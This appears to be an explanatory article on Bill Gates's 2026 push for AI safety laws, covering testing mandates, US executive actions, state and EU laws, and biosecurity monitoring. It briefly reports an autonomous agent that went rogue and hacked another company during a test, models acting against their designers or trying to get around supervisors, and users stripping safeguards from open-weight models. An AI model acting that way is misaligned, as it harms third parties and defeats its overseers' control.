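# Bill Gates's 2026 call for stronger limits on AI

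## What Gates said and why he changed his mind

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, led it while personal computers became common, and since 2008 has worked full time giving away the money he made there. On 26 August 2026 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words on his website, Gates Notes, titled "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical." He wrote that artificial intelligence will be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice", depending on what people decide now, and that he saw no plan for making those decisions.

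Gates was blunter in interviews published the same week. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he saw "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, "If we don't step up, the negatives will substantially outweigh the positives." Gates thinks AI will do more harm than good if governments leave it alone, but that they can still change that.

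### The August essay

Gates sorts the dangers into three groups and puts job losses first. US unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933 and eventually fell as demand and investment recovered. Gates concedes that AI may never push unemployment that high, but he expects many of the lost jobs not to come back, because AI substitutes for human thinking and leaves displaced workers with fewer jobs to move into. Entry-level and mid-level workers face the most risk.

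His second group is harm that people do with AI as a tool, which specialists call misuse. Instructions for bombs, computer viruses and biological weapons were online long before chatbots, but AI makes them easier to find and, more importantly, to act on. This lets a criminal with little skill attack a person, company or government. Gates adds that the same tools strengthen those who already have power, for example through weapons that kill without a human taking part in the decision. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay that ran as a guest column, he also wrote that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". The serious form of this problem is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can reliably correct or stop them. The distinction between misuse and loss of control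 matters throughout the debate because a measure that stops a terrorist from using a model may do nothing about a model that misbehaves on its own.

The third group concerns children and human relationships. Gates had few friends as a boy and learned to get on with different kinds of people through hard work and a lot of help from his mother. He doubts he would have made that effort if he'd had an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend, is always available and never gets angry.

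He offers three proposals for dealing with these dangers, ranked by priority. The first is to create national bodies that can set AI policy across government departments, as well as an international organization. The second is a category of work he calls Human Reserved, which society would keep for people even when machines could do it. The third is a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text or data that an AI model processes. AI companies usually charge by the token, so a token tax is in effect a tax on using AI.

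In his interviews Gates also demanded compulsory government checks on dangerous models. He has in mind both frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and open-weight models, whose developers publish the learned parameters so that anyone can copy, run and alter the models. Gates usually calls open-weight models "open source". He worries about alteration because a user who has the parameters can remove the safeguards, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring, that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

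### The benefits he expects

Despite these concerns, Gates does not oppose AI. He wants its benefits quickly, but complains that its problems are arriving at the same time instead of slowly.

In health care, Gates points to small American hospitals that have no specialist on site when a patient arrives with a stroke or heart attack. In extracts printed by the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, Gates (2026) cites Viz.ai, a program that nearly 2,000 US hospitals already use to analyse scans for strokes and other emergencies. In poor countries, he expects AI to have its fastest effect in farming, where most growers get neither reliable weather forecasts nor sound advice on seeds, soil or animal disease. He predicts that AI will soon give them better advice than the richest farmers get today. He has also met American families who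 nearly gave up on applying for health insurance, student grants or food aid because of the paperwork, and he thinks AI could eliminate most of it.

Gates told GeekWire that he expects AI to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce, and that job losses will hit rich countries first. His foundation is working to make AI models perform as well in African languages as in English. On 21 September he announced a coalition for global access to AI, as CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* reported. He also uses AI heavily himself, and told GeekWire about lying awake at three in the morning and asking a chatbot to help him understand sodium batteries.

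### From manageable to alarming

Three years earlier, in July 2023, Gates had argued in a blog post that the risks of AI were "real but manageable". Fortune (2023) reported the post as a dismissal of fears that AI could destroy humanity.

Gates's tone had shifted by January 2026. His annual letter was still optimistic, but now "with footnotes", as Fortune (2026) reported. It warned that bad actors could use open-source AI for bioterrorism and that AI would disrupt jobs. Pringle (2026) focused on the bioterrorism warning. Gates's proposal for a robot tax is older. He first made it nine years ago, and it was generally dismissed.

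So Gates already had most of his August worries in January, but his overall judgment changed. He went from being an optimist with reservations to thinking that AI is on course to do more harm than good. He also now thinks the danger of losing control of AI, which he had placed "many years from now", is closer.

He gave two reasons in an interview with The New York Times, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). One is that recent progress in AI had far exceeded his expectations. He said technology has stunned him three times: in 1980, when he first saw a graphical user interface, the windows and icons that later made personal computers easy to use; in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders came to his house to demonstrate what became ChatGPT; and in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI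 company Anthropic. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he concluded that such tools are now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

He is a competent judge of his own field, so his account deserves some weight. But programming is only one field, and it suits AI because a computer can run a piece of code and check whether it works. Extending the claim to loan officers and nurses needs a further argument. In the essay, Gates argues that people underrate AI because it still makes mistakes, and that researchers are fixing this quickly by building models that check their own work. If he is right about reliability, the claim about programmers extends easily to those other jobs.

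Gates relies on other people's expertise about the risk of losing control of AI. He told GeekWire about an 11 August podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In Greenblatt's view, developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems as the technology improves, and sufficiently advanced models could end up working against their makers. Gates was struck that such an expert would say this aloud.

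### Five thresholds

His other reason concerns the industry's conduct. For years, Gates says, people in AI described certain developments as points at which they would stop and think hard before going further. He named five to GeekWire:

- AI makes it easier to build a biological weapon.
- AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack.
- People become emotionally dependent on machines.
- AI wipes out large numbers of jobs.
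- AI systems slip out of their developers' control.

Gates says the world is now "in the process of crossing every single one" of them. Companies, he says, have carried on at full speed and hope the good will outweigh the bad.

Some of the five thresholds have been crossed more clearly than others. Gates has since been definite about biology and cyberattacks. In late September he told the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein that AI had crossed both thresholds early in the year, citing examples such as models that find security flaws in code that humans had checked for more than 20 years. Developers can also test for these abilities before releasing a model. On jobs, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *'The most dangerous thing'* that Gates said in the same conversation that AI had so far created more jobs than it had destroyed. In August he had described white-collar work as "already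 being hit modestly". He therefore expects the world to cross the threshold of mass job loss, but by his own account it has not done so yet.

Gates attributes the thresholds to things people in the industry said over the years, rather than to a single written commitment that a company could be held to. His charge of broken promises is strongest where a developer wrote down a specific danger level and a specific response. On emotional dependence and unemployment, he comes closer to accusing the industry of forgetting its own warnings.

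### What executives tell him

Reporters gave a good deal of attention to Gates's claim that the people who run AI companies are privately frightened but keep quiet in public because they are raising money. He says colleagues tell those who admit to downsides that they are hurting the industry's public relations while it tries to raise trillions of dollars. "I know they're all worried," he told GeekWire, or at least all the ones he knows, "which is basically everybody but Elon [Musk]." He mentioned many of the leaders by name to Axios.

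This is hearsay from an unusually well-placed witness. Gates knows these people, and OpenAI's leaders showed him their product in his home before the public saw it. An admission that could cost the speaker money also tends to be more believable than a boast. But the public has only Gates's summary of the admissions, so outsiders cannot check whether a "worried" executive fears a pandemic, unemployment or bad publicity. Gates's account also covers only people who choose to talk to him about AI, and their views may not be typical.

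Some AI leaders have voiced their worries publicly. Gates praised Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the person most open about the downsides, and complained that others attack Amodei for it. By December, Gates was endorsing published proposals for AI limits from Amodei and from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. It is therefore plausible that insiders also worry privately, but that is only evidence of what they believe, and the danger itself has to be shown by other means.

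### Gates as a messenger

Gates conceded to The New York Times that he might be a flawed messenger. The Tech Brew newsletter quoted his remark that he may now be the "shrillest voice" on AI risk.

Gates has a financial conflict of interest. His fortune comes from Microsoft, which is racing to help corporate customers adopt AI and had put $13 billion into OpenAI by 2023. Gates himself had worked with OpenAI since 2016. He left Microsoft's board in 2020, and he responds to the conflict by saying that he is a technologist and insider who no longer has the profit motive of running a company and has spent decades on philanthropic work on inequality. He avoided criticizing Microsoft or any other company by name.

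These ties may give him reasons to favor some of his proposals and oppose others, but they don't determine whether the proposals are good. A tax on tokens would cost Microsoft and its customers money, so on that point he argues against the interests of the company that made him rich. Mandatory review is less clear-cut, because large firms can usually afford the cost of regulation more easily than small ones.

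In 2000, a judge in a landmark federal case found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while Gates ran the company. A critic may reasonably find it odd that he now asks the next generation of technology companies for restraint. Gates recognizes this and tries to use it to his advantage, suggesting that a warning that the world is not ready is "even more poignant" when it comes from someone who loves innovation.

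Gates's biggest liability is his past contact with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The two men were in contact from 2011 until late 2014, although Epstein had admitted in a Florida court in 2008 to soliciting a minor for prostitution. The release of Epstein's emails early in 2026 drew new attention to the contact, and Gates pulled out of an AI conference that February. On 10 June he gave the House Oversight Committee a voluntary interview of nearly six hours. According to the Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said he "should never have met with Epstein in the first place" and had seen no sign of ongoing crimes. According to PBS, he also said that he broke off contact once he realized Epstein would never keep his philanthropic promises, and that Epstein had tried to use knowledge of Gates's affairs to pressure him into resuming it.

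Lawmakers had different impressions of Gates. Fortune (2026) quoted the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi, who found him "combative" and not very candid, while another committee member said Gates was answering the questions. GeekWire noted that no one has accused Gates of wrongdoing in the case. When Axios asked whether the case could undercut his message on AI, he compared it to the Microsoft antitrust trial and his divorce, earlier troubles that had limited his ability to speak out.

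All this affects how far to trust Gates when his word is the only evidence, as it is for the private fears of executives. Other people can test whether a model can help design a virus, so that question depends little on his credibility.

### The autumn interviews and the December letter

Gates kept at it through the autumn, and his language hardened.

- **27 September.** On NBC's *Meet the Press*, Gates said that AI needs safeguards beyond self-regulation and called on Congress to legislate, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (2026). Chen (2026), in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards*, reported that he sees bad actors with AI tools as the more present danger. A preview two days earlier had carried his warning that AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths".
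- **29 September.** On Ezra Klein's podcast he called AI the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near, and called reliance on self-regulation "insane".
- **22 October.** On the technology podcast *Decoder* he denied being a doomsayer but predicted twenty turbulent years for work and the distribution of income, according to a Chinese-language summary, Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨最新访谈* (2026).
- **3 December.** At the Axios AI+ Summit he said he expects significant cyberattacks to make headlines every week in the coming years, and hoped such incidents would get the United States to "wake up".
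- **4 December.** He published an open letter to the incoming US Congress.

News reports differ by a day on the letter's date. The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026) gives Thursday, 3 December. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, gives Friday, and Times of Oman's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2026) says Gates announced the letter on X on Friday morning. Friday, 4 December, is better supported. Fried's story went online at 08:01 GMT that day, one minute past midnight in Seattle, so the Thursday date may come from a time-zone difference or from confusion with Thursday's summit.

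In his August essay, Gates addressed the world and admitted to having more questions than answers. In December he wrote to the members and members-elect of the 120th Congress, whose term begins in January 2027, and gave them an agenda for their first 100 days. *My open letter to Congress about AI* opens by rejecting the comparison with personal computers and the internet as "totally misleading", on the grounds that AI is the first technology that can think like a human. A small change in wording also reflects the change in mood. Gates had always wanted innovation to go faster, but in August he wrote that his feelings about AI were "more complicated", and in December he called them "different".

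Stan (2026), in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*, and Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, both list the seven steps in his order:

1. Lawmakers and their staff use AI in their own work, for example to analyse bills and budgets.
2. Congress funds trials of AI in public services and keeps human help available.
3. One body in the executive branch directs AI policy across all federal agencies.
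4. The government tracks job losses better, pays for retraining now and considers tax rules that favour employment over automation.
5. Developers of the most advanced models share safety evaluations before release and report serious incidents, and regulators get the power to enforce limits.
6. Federal standards, including age checks, govern AI companions that minors use.
7. The country builds stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological threats, with an early-warning system.

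In the first two steps, Gates asks for more use of AI, which fits the benefits he described in August. The seven steps don't include the international organization, which was his top priority in August alongside national bodies. He asks separately for cooperation with other countries, including China, and wants progress by the time President Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027. Fried called the letter a rare request for specific domestic laws from a man whose political work has mostly concerned global health. The fifth step is the most demanding because it also includes a ban on releasing sufficiently powerful models in any form that lets users remove the safeguards.

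## Safety testing required by law before release

American AI companies already test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, but they mostly decide for themselves which tests to run and whether the results are good enough. In the fifth step of his December letter, Gates asks Congress to limit that discretion. Developers would have to show the government their evaluations, covering biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents in a standardized way, according to The News International. A federal regulator would have the power to enforce limits.

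A safety evaluation is a set of tests that measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might check whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it tries to get around the people supervising it. Sharing the results would alert officials to a danger before the public is exposed to it, and incident reports would show them what the tests had missed. Only the enforcement power would stop a company from releasing the model anyway, and most objections to mandatory testing concern that power.

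Recent accidents have strengthened the case for a legal duty. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its autonomous agents had gone rogue during a security test and hacked into another company. Reuters linked the disclosure to a sudden rise in support for federal intervention. Gates added his support, telling NBC that safeguards and monitoring have to be "a required thing". In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued, along with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others, that companies had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow (ARI, 2026).

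The release check Gates demands might have come too late to prevent the OpenAI accident, because the agent did its damage during a test. The coalition wants outsiders to examine models before companies use them internally, as well as before release. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has called for mandatory incident reports, the power to investigate serious incidents and more visibility into internal use. The reporting duty Gates proposes would cover some of this.

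### The June executive order

Federal testing currently rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lays out this process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
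2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and officials help choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model. The public may get it later. Many accounts, including the law firm King & Spalding's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, instead describe the period as a review before public release.

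The review's length was a compromise. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Every step is voluntary for the developer, and under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The White House said that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The White House also lacked a legal basis for going further. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that a mandatory permit system would need either an existing statute that allows it or a new one from Congress.

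Gates told GeekWire in August that the arrangement "seems so empty to me". He asked what threshold the government examines and what it does when a model crosses it.

The order partly answers Gates's first question by calling for a threshold, but the threshold is classified and based only on cyber abilities. A model would not qualify because it could help make a biological weapon or because it deceived its supervisors. The order answers his second question more clearly, and the answer supports his complaint. A developer whose model crosses the threshold may choose whether to show it to the government.

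The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for lawmakers, identified similar gaps. Major developers might refuse to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target for attackers. The mandatory scheme that Gates wants would create the same risk.

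Still, calling the order "empty" understates its value. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capability. If Congress later made testing compulsory, it could start from that benchmark and add consequences.

### A finished framework that nobody can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn this outline into a working framework. The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

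After officials met technology companies on 4 August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out some of the cheaper models that anyone can download. The exemption would spare smaller developers a burden, but cheaper models can still cause harm.

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) reported in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers. In early November The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Gates's questions may therefore have good answers that only officials and some companies have seen. But a secret threshold cannot reassure the public, and independent researchers cannot check whether officials set it at the right level.

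### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and the Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The controls took both models off the market for everyone, probably because it is hard to identify foreign users of an online service. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Conner.

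Next, on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, reported that OpenAI objected to making such government access "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

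Several analysts concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argued that the framework was voluntary in name only, because every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. (Conner wrote both this article and the *Lawfare* piece, so they are not independent.) The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the technology journalist Lee agreed in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026).

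The label fits what happened in June and July, with some reservations. OpenAI consented to the request, and nobody knows whether the government would have blocked GPT-5.6 if the company had refused. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits. It warns that under the present arrangement a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a company's model while a favored competitor released its own.

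Gates's two questions reveal different faults in the June order and the export controls. The order has a threshold but attaches no consequence to crossing it. The export controls had an immediate and severe consequence, but officials never published the threshold that Anthropic had crossed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the pattern as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. By the time Gates complained of emptiness, the government had shown that it could stop a release but had not said when it would.

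### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not just machines far beyond human ability, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The first firm deadlines came on 3 December, the day before Gates published his letter. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

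Outside auditors would be a real improvement, since a company has obvious reasons to go easy on itself. But these deadlines concern how companies organize and check their work, and do not set a level of capability at which a company must hold a model back. A company that ignored its auditor would break a promise to the White House, but no law penalizes that. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on the January standards, because auditors need standards to check companies against.

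### What the law already requires elsewhere

The largest American developers already have to follow some of the legal rules for frontier models. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Which models it covers | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose "systemic risk" because their training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the European Commission can restrict or recall a model |
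| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

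An operation here is a single arithmetic step in training the model. By counting operations, a company can work out a definite answer to Gates's first question in advance. But the count measures the size of the training run, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. The NSA's cyber benchmark measures a dangerous ability directly, but because it is secret, outsiders can't check it.

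The laws differ more in the powers they give governments. California can fine a developer that hides an incident or breaks its own published framework, but developers do not need the state's approval to release a model. The EU does not approve models in advance either. However, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026, and its power to restrict or recall a model is close to what Gates wants for a US regulator. The reporting duty he proposes would mostly extend California's existing requirements to the whole country, but a federal power to hold back a dangerous model would be new in American law.

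A federal statute could also weaken these protections if it overrode state laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the first year of California's law, argues that how the state carries it out will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

### The case for keeping it voluntary

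A legal duty to test AI models is useful only if the tests are good, and some are poor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the model was just trained to do well on them. A regulator that relied on such a test might block a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one and create false confidence in it.

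This argument is strong against a simple pass mark for loss of control, but much weaker against a duty to hand over evidence. Cotra complains that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment, and compulsory disclosure would help with that. Cyber abilities are also easier to test than loss of control, because a model either breaks into the target system or fails to. Congress could reasonably demand evidence on every major danger now and attach automatic restrictions only where the tests are good enough.

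Voluntary schemes are also quicker to set up. The administration went from a signed order to a finished framework in about two months, whereas federal agencies writing binding rules usually have to publish a draft, take public comments and defend the result in court. Because AI companies release new models every few months, a statute that fixed particular tests would soon be out of date. Congress can avoid this by writing the duties into law and letting a technical agency update the tests, but that would give the agency considerable discretion.

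Delay also worries people who see AI as a race with China. RANE warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win. In the two June episodes, Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days and OpenAI's broad launch came about 12 days late, both less than the 30 days in the executive order. Delays of that length seem unlikely to decide a technological race. Uncertainty probably does more harm, because foreign customers who have lost access overnight have reason to look for another supplier. A review with a published deadline would cause less uncertainty than surprise export controls, though one with no deadline could cause more.

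Regulation can also entrench the companies it is supposed to restrain, because evaluations, auditors and lawyers cost roughly the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. This is a reason for some suspicion when a large company asks for rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wants mandatory testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that models must pass before deployment. California's revenue test protects small developers from the heaviest duties, but a small company can also build a dangerous model, so any exemption based on size accepts some of that risk.

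Perhaps regulators should worry more than they do that mandatory testing would give officials political leverage over companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. Officials might begin by demanding safety tests and end by demanding control over what a model says. The Center for American Progress, which agrees with the institute on little else, has much the same fear about Trump. The institute wants testing to stay voluntary, while the Center wants Congress to set the terms, with public disclosure, a right to go to court and possibly a congressional override. The events of June favor the Center's approach, because officials used their leverage even under the voluntary system, with no published rules to limit them.

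Gates told NBC that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough". He was exaggerating, but the industry has moved toward his position. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts and revise its tests faster than most agencies. But without a law requiring companies to take part, any company that disliked the results could leave.

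### Who would draw the line

Gates's proposal does not fully answer his first question. He wants the rules to cover the "most advanced" models, but a developer can't easily tell from that phrase whether its next model will count. Lorica (2026), a self-described skeptic of new regulation, raised the same difficulty in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* about a narrower plan to make companies evaluate models before using them to build their successors. He asked who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

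A bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have independent verifiers examine the most powerful models and report at least twice a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing office. The center would work with security agencies and outside experts to define acceptable risk. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article supporting the bill, compares the process to an independent crash test.

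*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes a scale of hazard levels, based on how the US government classifies nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would require its own safeguards. Agencies would publish the scale within six months. Both plans answer Gates's questions better than he does, because they specify who sets the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it. Neither solves the problem of immature tests, so assigning a hazard level for loss of control would still require a reliable way to measure that risk.

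### Why Gates does not want to rely on lawsuits

Gates rejects liability law as a substitute for safety rules, and compares AI with aircraft and drugs. Under a liability approach, a government could let victims sue developers after harm occurs instead of checking models in advance. The advantages are that no official has to predict which model will be dangerous, and that the company, which knows its product best, has a financial reason to make it safe.

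In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the Food and Drug Administration requires evidence from trials before a company can sell a new drug. The law requires these checks even though manufacturers also face lawsuits when something goes wrong.

The comparison works best for the largest dangers. Compensation comes after the harm, and no company could pay for a pandemic. If a disaster would bankrupt a developer, it has no further financial reason to guard against one ten times larger. Victims might also struggle to prove that a particular model caused the harm, especially if a criminal had used several tools. For smaller and more frequent harms, such as bad financial advice from a chatbot, lawsuits may work well.

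AI models are harder to test before release than aircraft or drugs. Engineers know a good deal about how wings fail, and a drug trial tests a specific treatment for a specific condition, but a general-purpose model has many uses, and users keep finding new ones after release. Drug trials also take years, which would be a long delay for a technology that changes every few months. Gates's demand is less strict than drug approval, since developers would share evaluations without having to prove their models safe.

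Safety rules could also make lawsuits work better. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* notes that courts are less certain who is liable without agreed standards. If the law specified which tests a careful developer runs, a victim could point to any that the company skipped.

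## Monitoring models that could help make biological weapons

Gates's most specific safety proposal covers how people use AI models after release, which testing before release can't show. He told GeekWire in August that the law should require monitoring of any model capable of designing new molecules, because that ability could let someone engineer a new disease. The requirement would apply to free and commercial models, and a company could not avoid it by copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. Gates called this "kind of like common sense" and complained that he had seen no specific proposal to do it.

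His description of the idea has varied. In his New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran, he called for mandatory reviews of any system that someone could use to make new molecules and start a pandemic. He also wanted international agreements with clear criteria for monitoring and restricting such risks. A month later he told Ezra Klein that all AI models need a layer of safeguards and monitoring, according to Constantin. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, reported that he also wants developers to keep records that let the authorities see how people use their models.

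Gates does not think a kill switch would be enough, because anyone trying to prevent misuse needs "insight and records of what's being done". A kill switch helps when a model misbehaves, but when a terrorist uses a model that is working normally, nobody knows to switch it off unless someone is monitoring how it is used.

### How monitoring could work

Gates leaves the machinery open. AI developers and DNA manufacturers already use versions of four measures that a law could make compulsory:

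1. A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, reads each request and answer and estimates whether they concern dangerous biology. The developer can then block the answer, pass the request to a weaker model or alert a human reviewer.
2. The developer keeps logs for a set period. Reviewers can look for a suspicious pattern over weeks of use, and investigators can reconstruct what someone asked.
3. Scientists who prove who they are and where they work get looser filters, so that they can ask questions the model would refuse to answer for a stranger.
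4. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, and check the customer. This works whichever model the customer used, and even if the customer used none.

Anthropic's monitoring suggests what a legal monitoring scheme might find. In September the company disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its Claude models. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes one involving a researcher studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a second user, who hid their identity, had Claude rework toxins for a national programme. Anthropic banned the accounts.

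Monitoring can catch suspicious work, but a banned user can try a competitor's model. Anthropic also decided for itself what to look for and what to disclose. A law could make every developer look for the same warning signs and report serious cases to one agency. The law would also have to name that agency. In his December letter, which cites Anthropic's report, Gates complains that it is often unclear "who has the lead on bioterrorism defense".

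### "A billion deaths"

Gates told NBC on 27 September that AI is "certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths", or about one person in eight. Some coverage inflated the figure to "billions", including *Bill Gates Says AI Could Cause Billions of Deaths* (Bolt, 2026). Gates conceded in the same interview that killing everyone would be "pretty hard" (Reyes, 2026, *AI could be used to kill 1 billion people, Bill Gates warns*).

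Two days later, he made a smaller but more definite claim to Klein, saying that AI's ability "to empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions" already "exists today". He said small groups with the latest tools could make a pathogen "worse than smallpox", which used to take the resources of a state.

Gates became more alarmed about bioterrorism during 2026. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in January he called an attack designed with open-source AI a greater risk than a natural pandemic. Tech Brew reported that by August he put the risk of bioterrorism at about 50 times that of a natural pandemic.

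The 50 is hard to take literally as a ratio of probabilities. If a natural pandemic as bad as Covid has a 2 percent chance of starting in a given year, fifty times that would make an attack on the same scale certain every year. Gates may mean that an attack could kill far more people, or he may be counting much smaller attacks. He gave a well-known talk on pandemics in 2015, long before ChatGPT, and later wrote a book about them, so his views deserve consideration. But these figures are his own estimates, and supporting them requires evidence of what AI lets people do.

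AI might help a beginner make a known pathogen, help a trained scientist do more, or design an agent that does not exist in nature. Gates tends not to distinguish between these abilities, though the evidence for each is different.

### Help for beginners

The best public evidence on beginners comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could do without those filters.

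Participants worked alone on five tasks: handling tiny volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless type common in gene therapy. Nobody gave the participants instructions or told them which materials to use. The trial mainly tested whether they could complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

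Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five separate tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The strongest hint of a benefit was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded.

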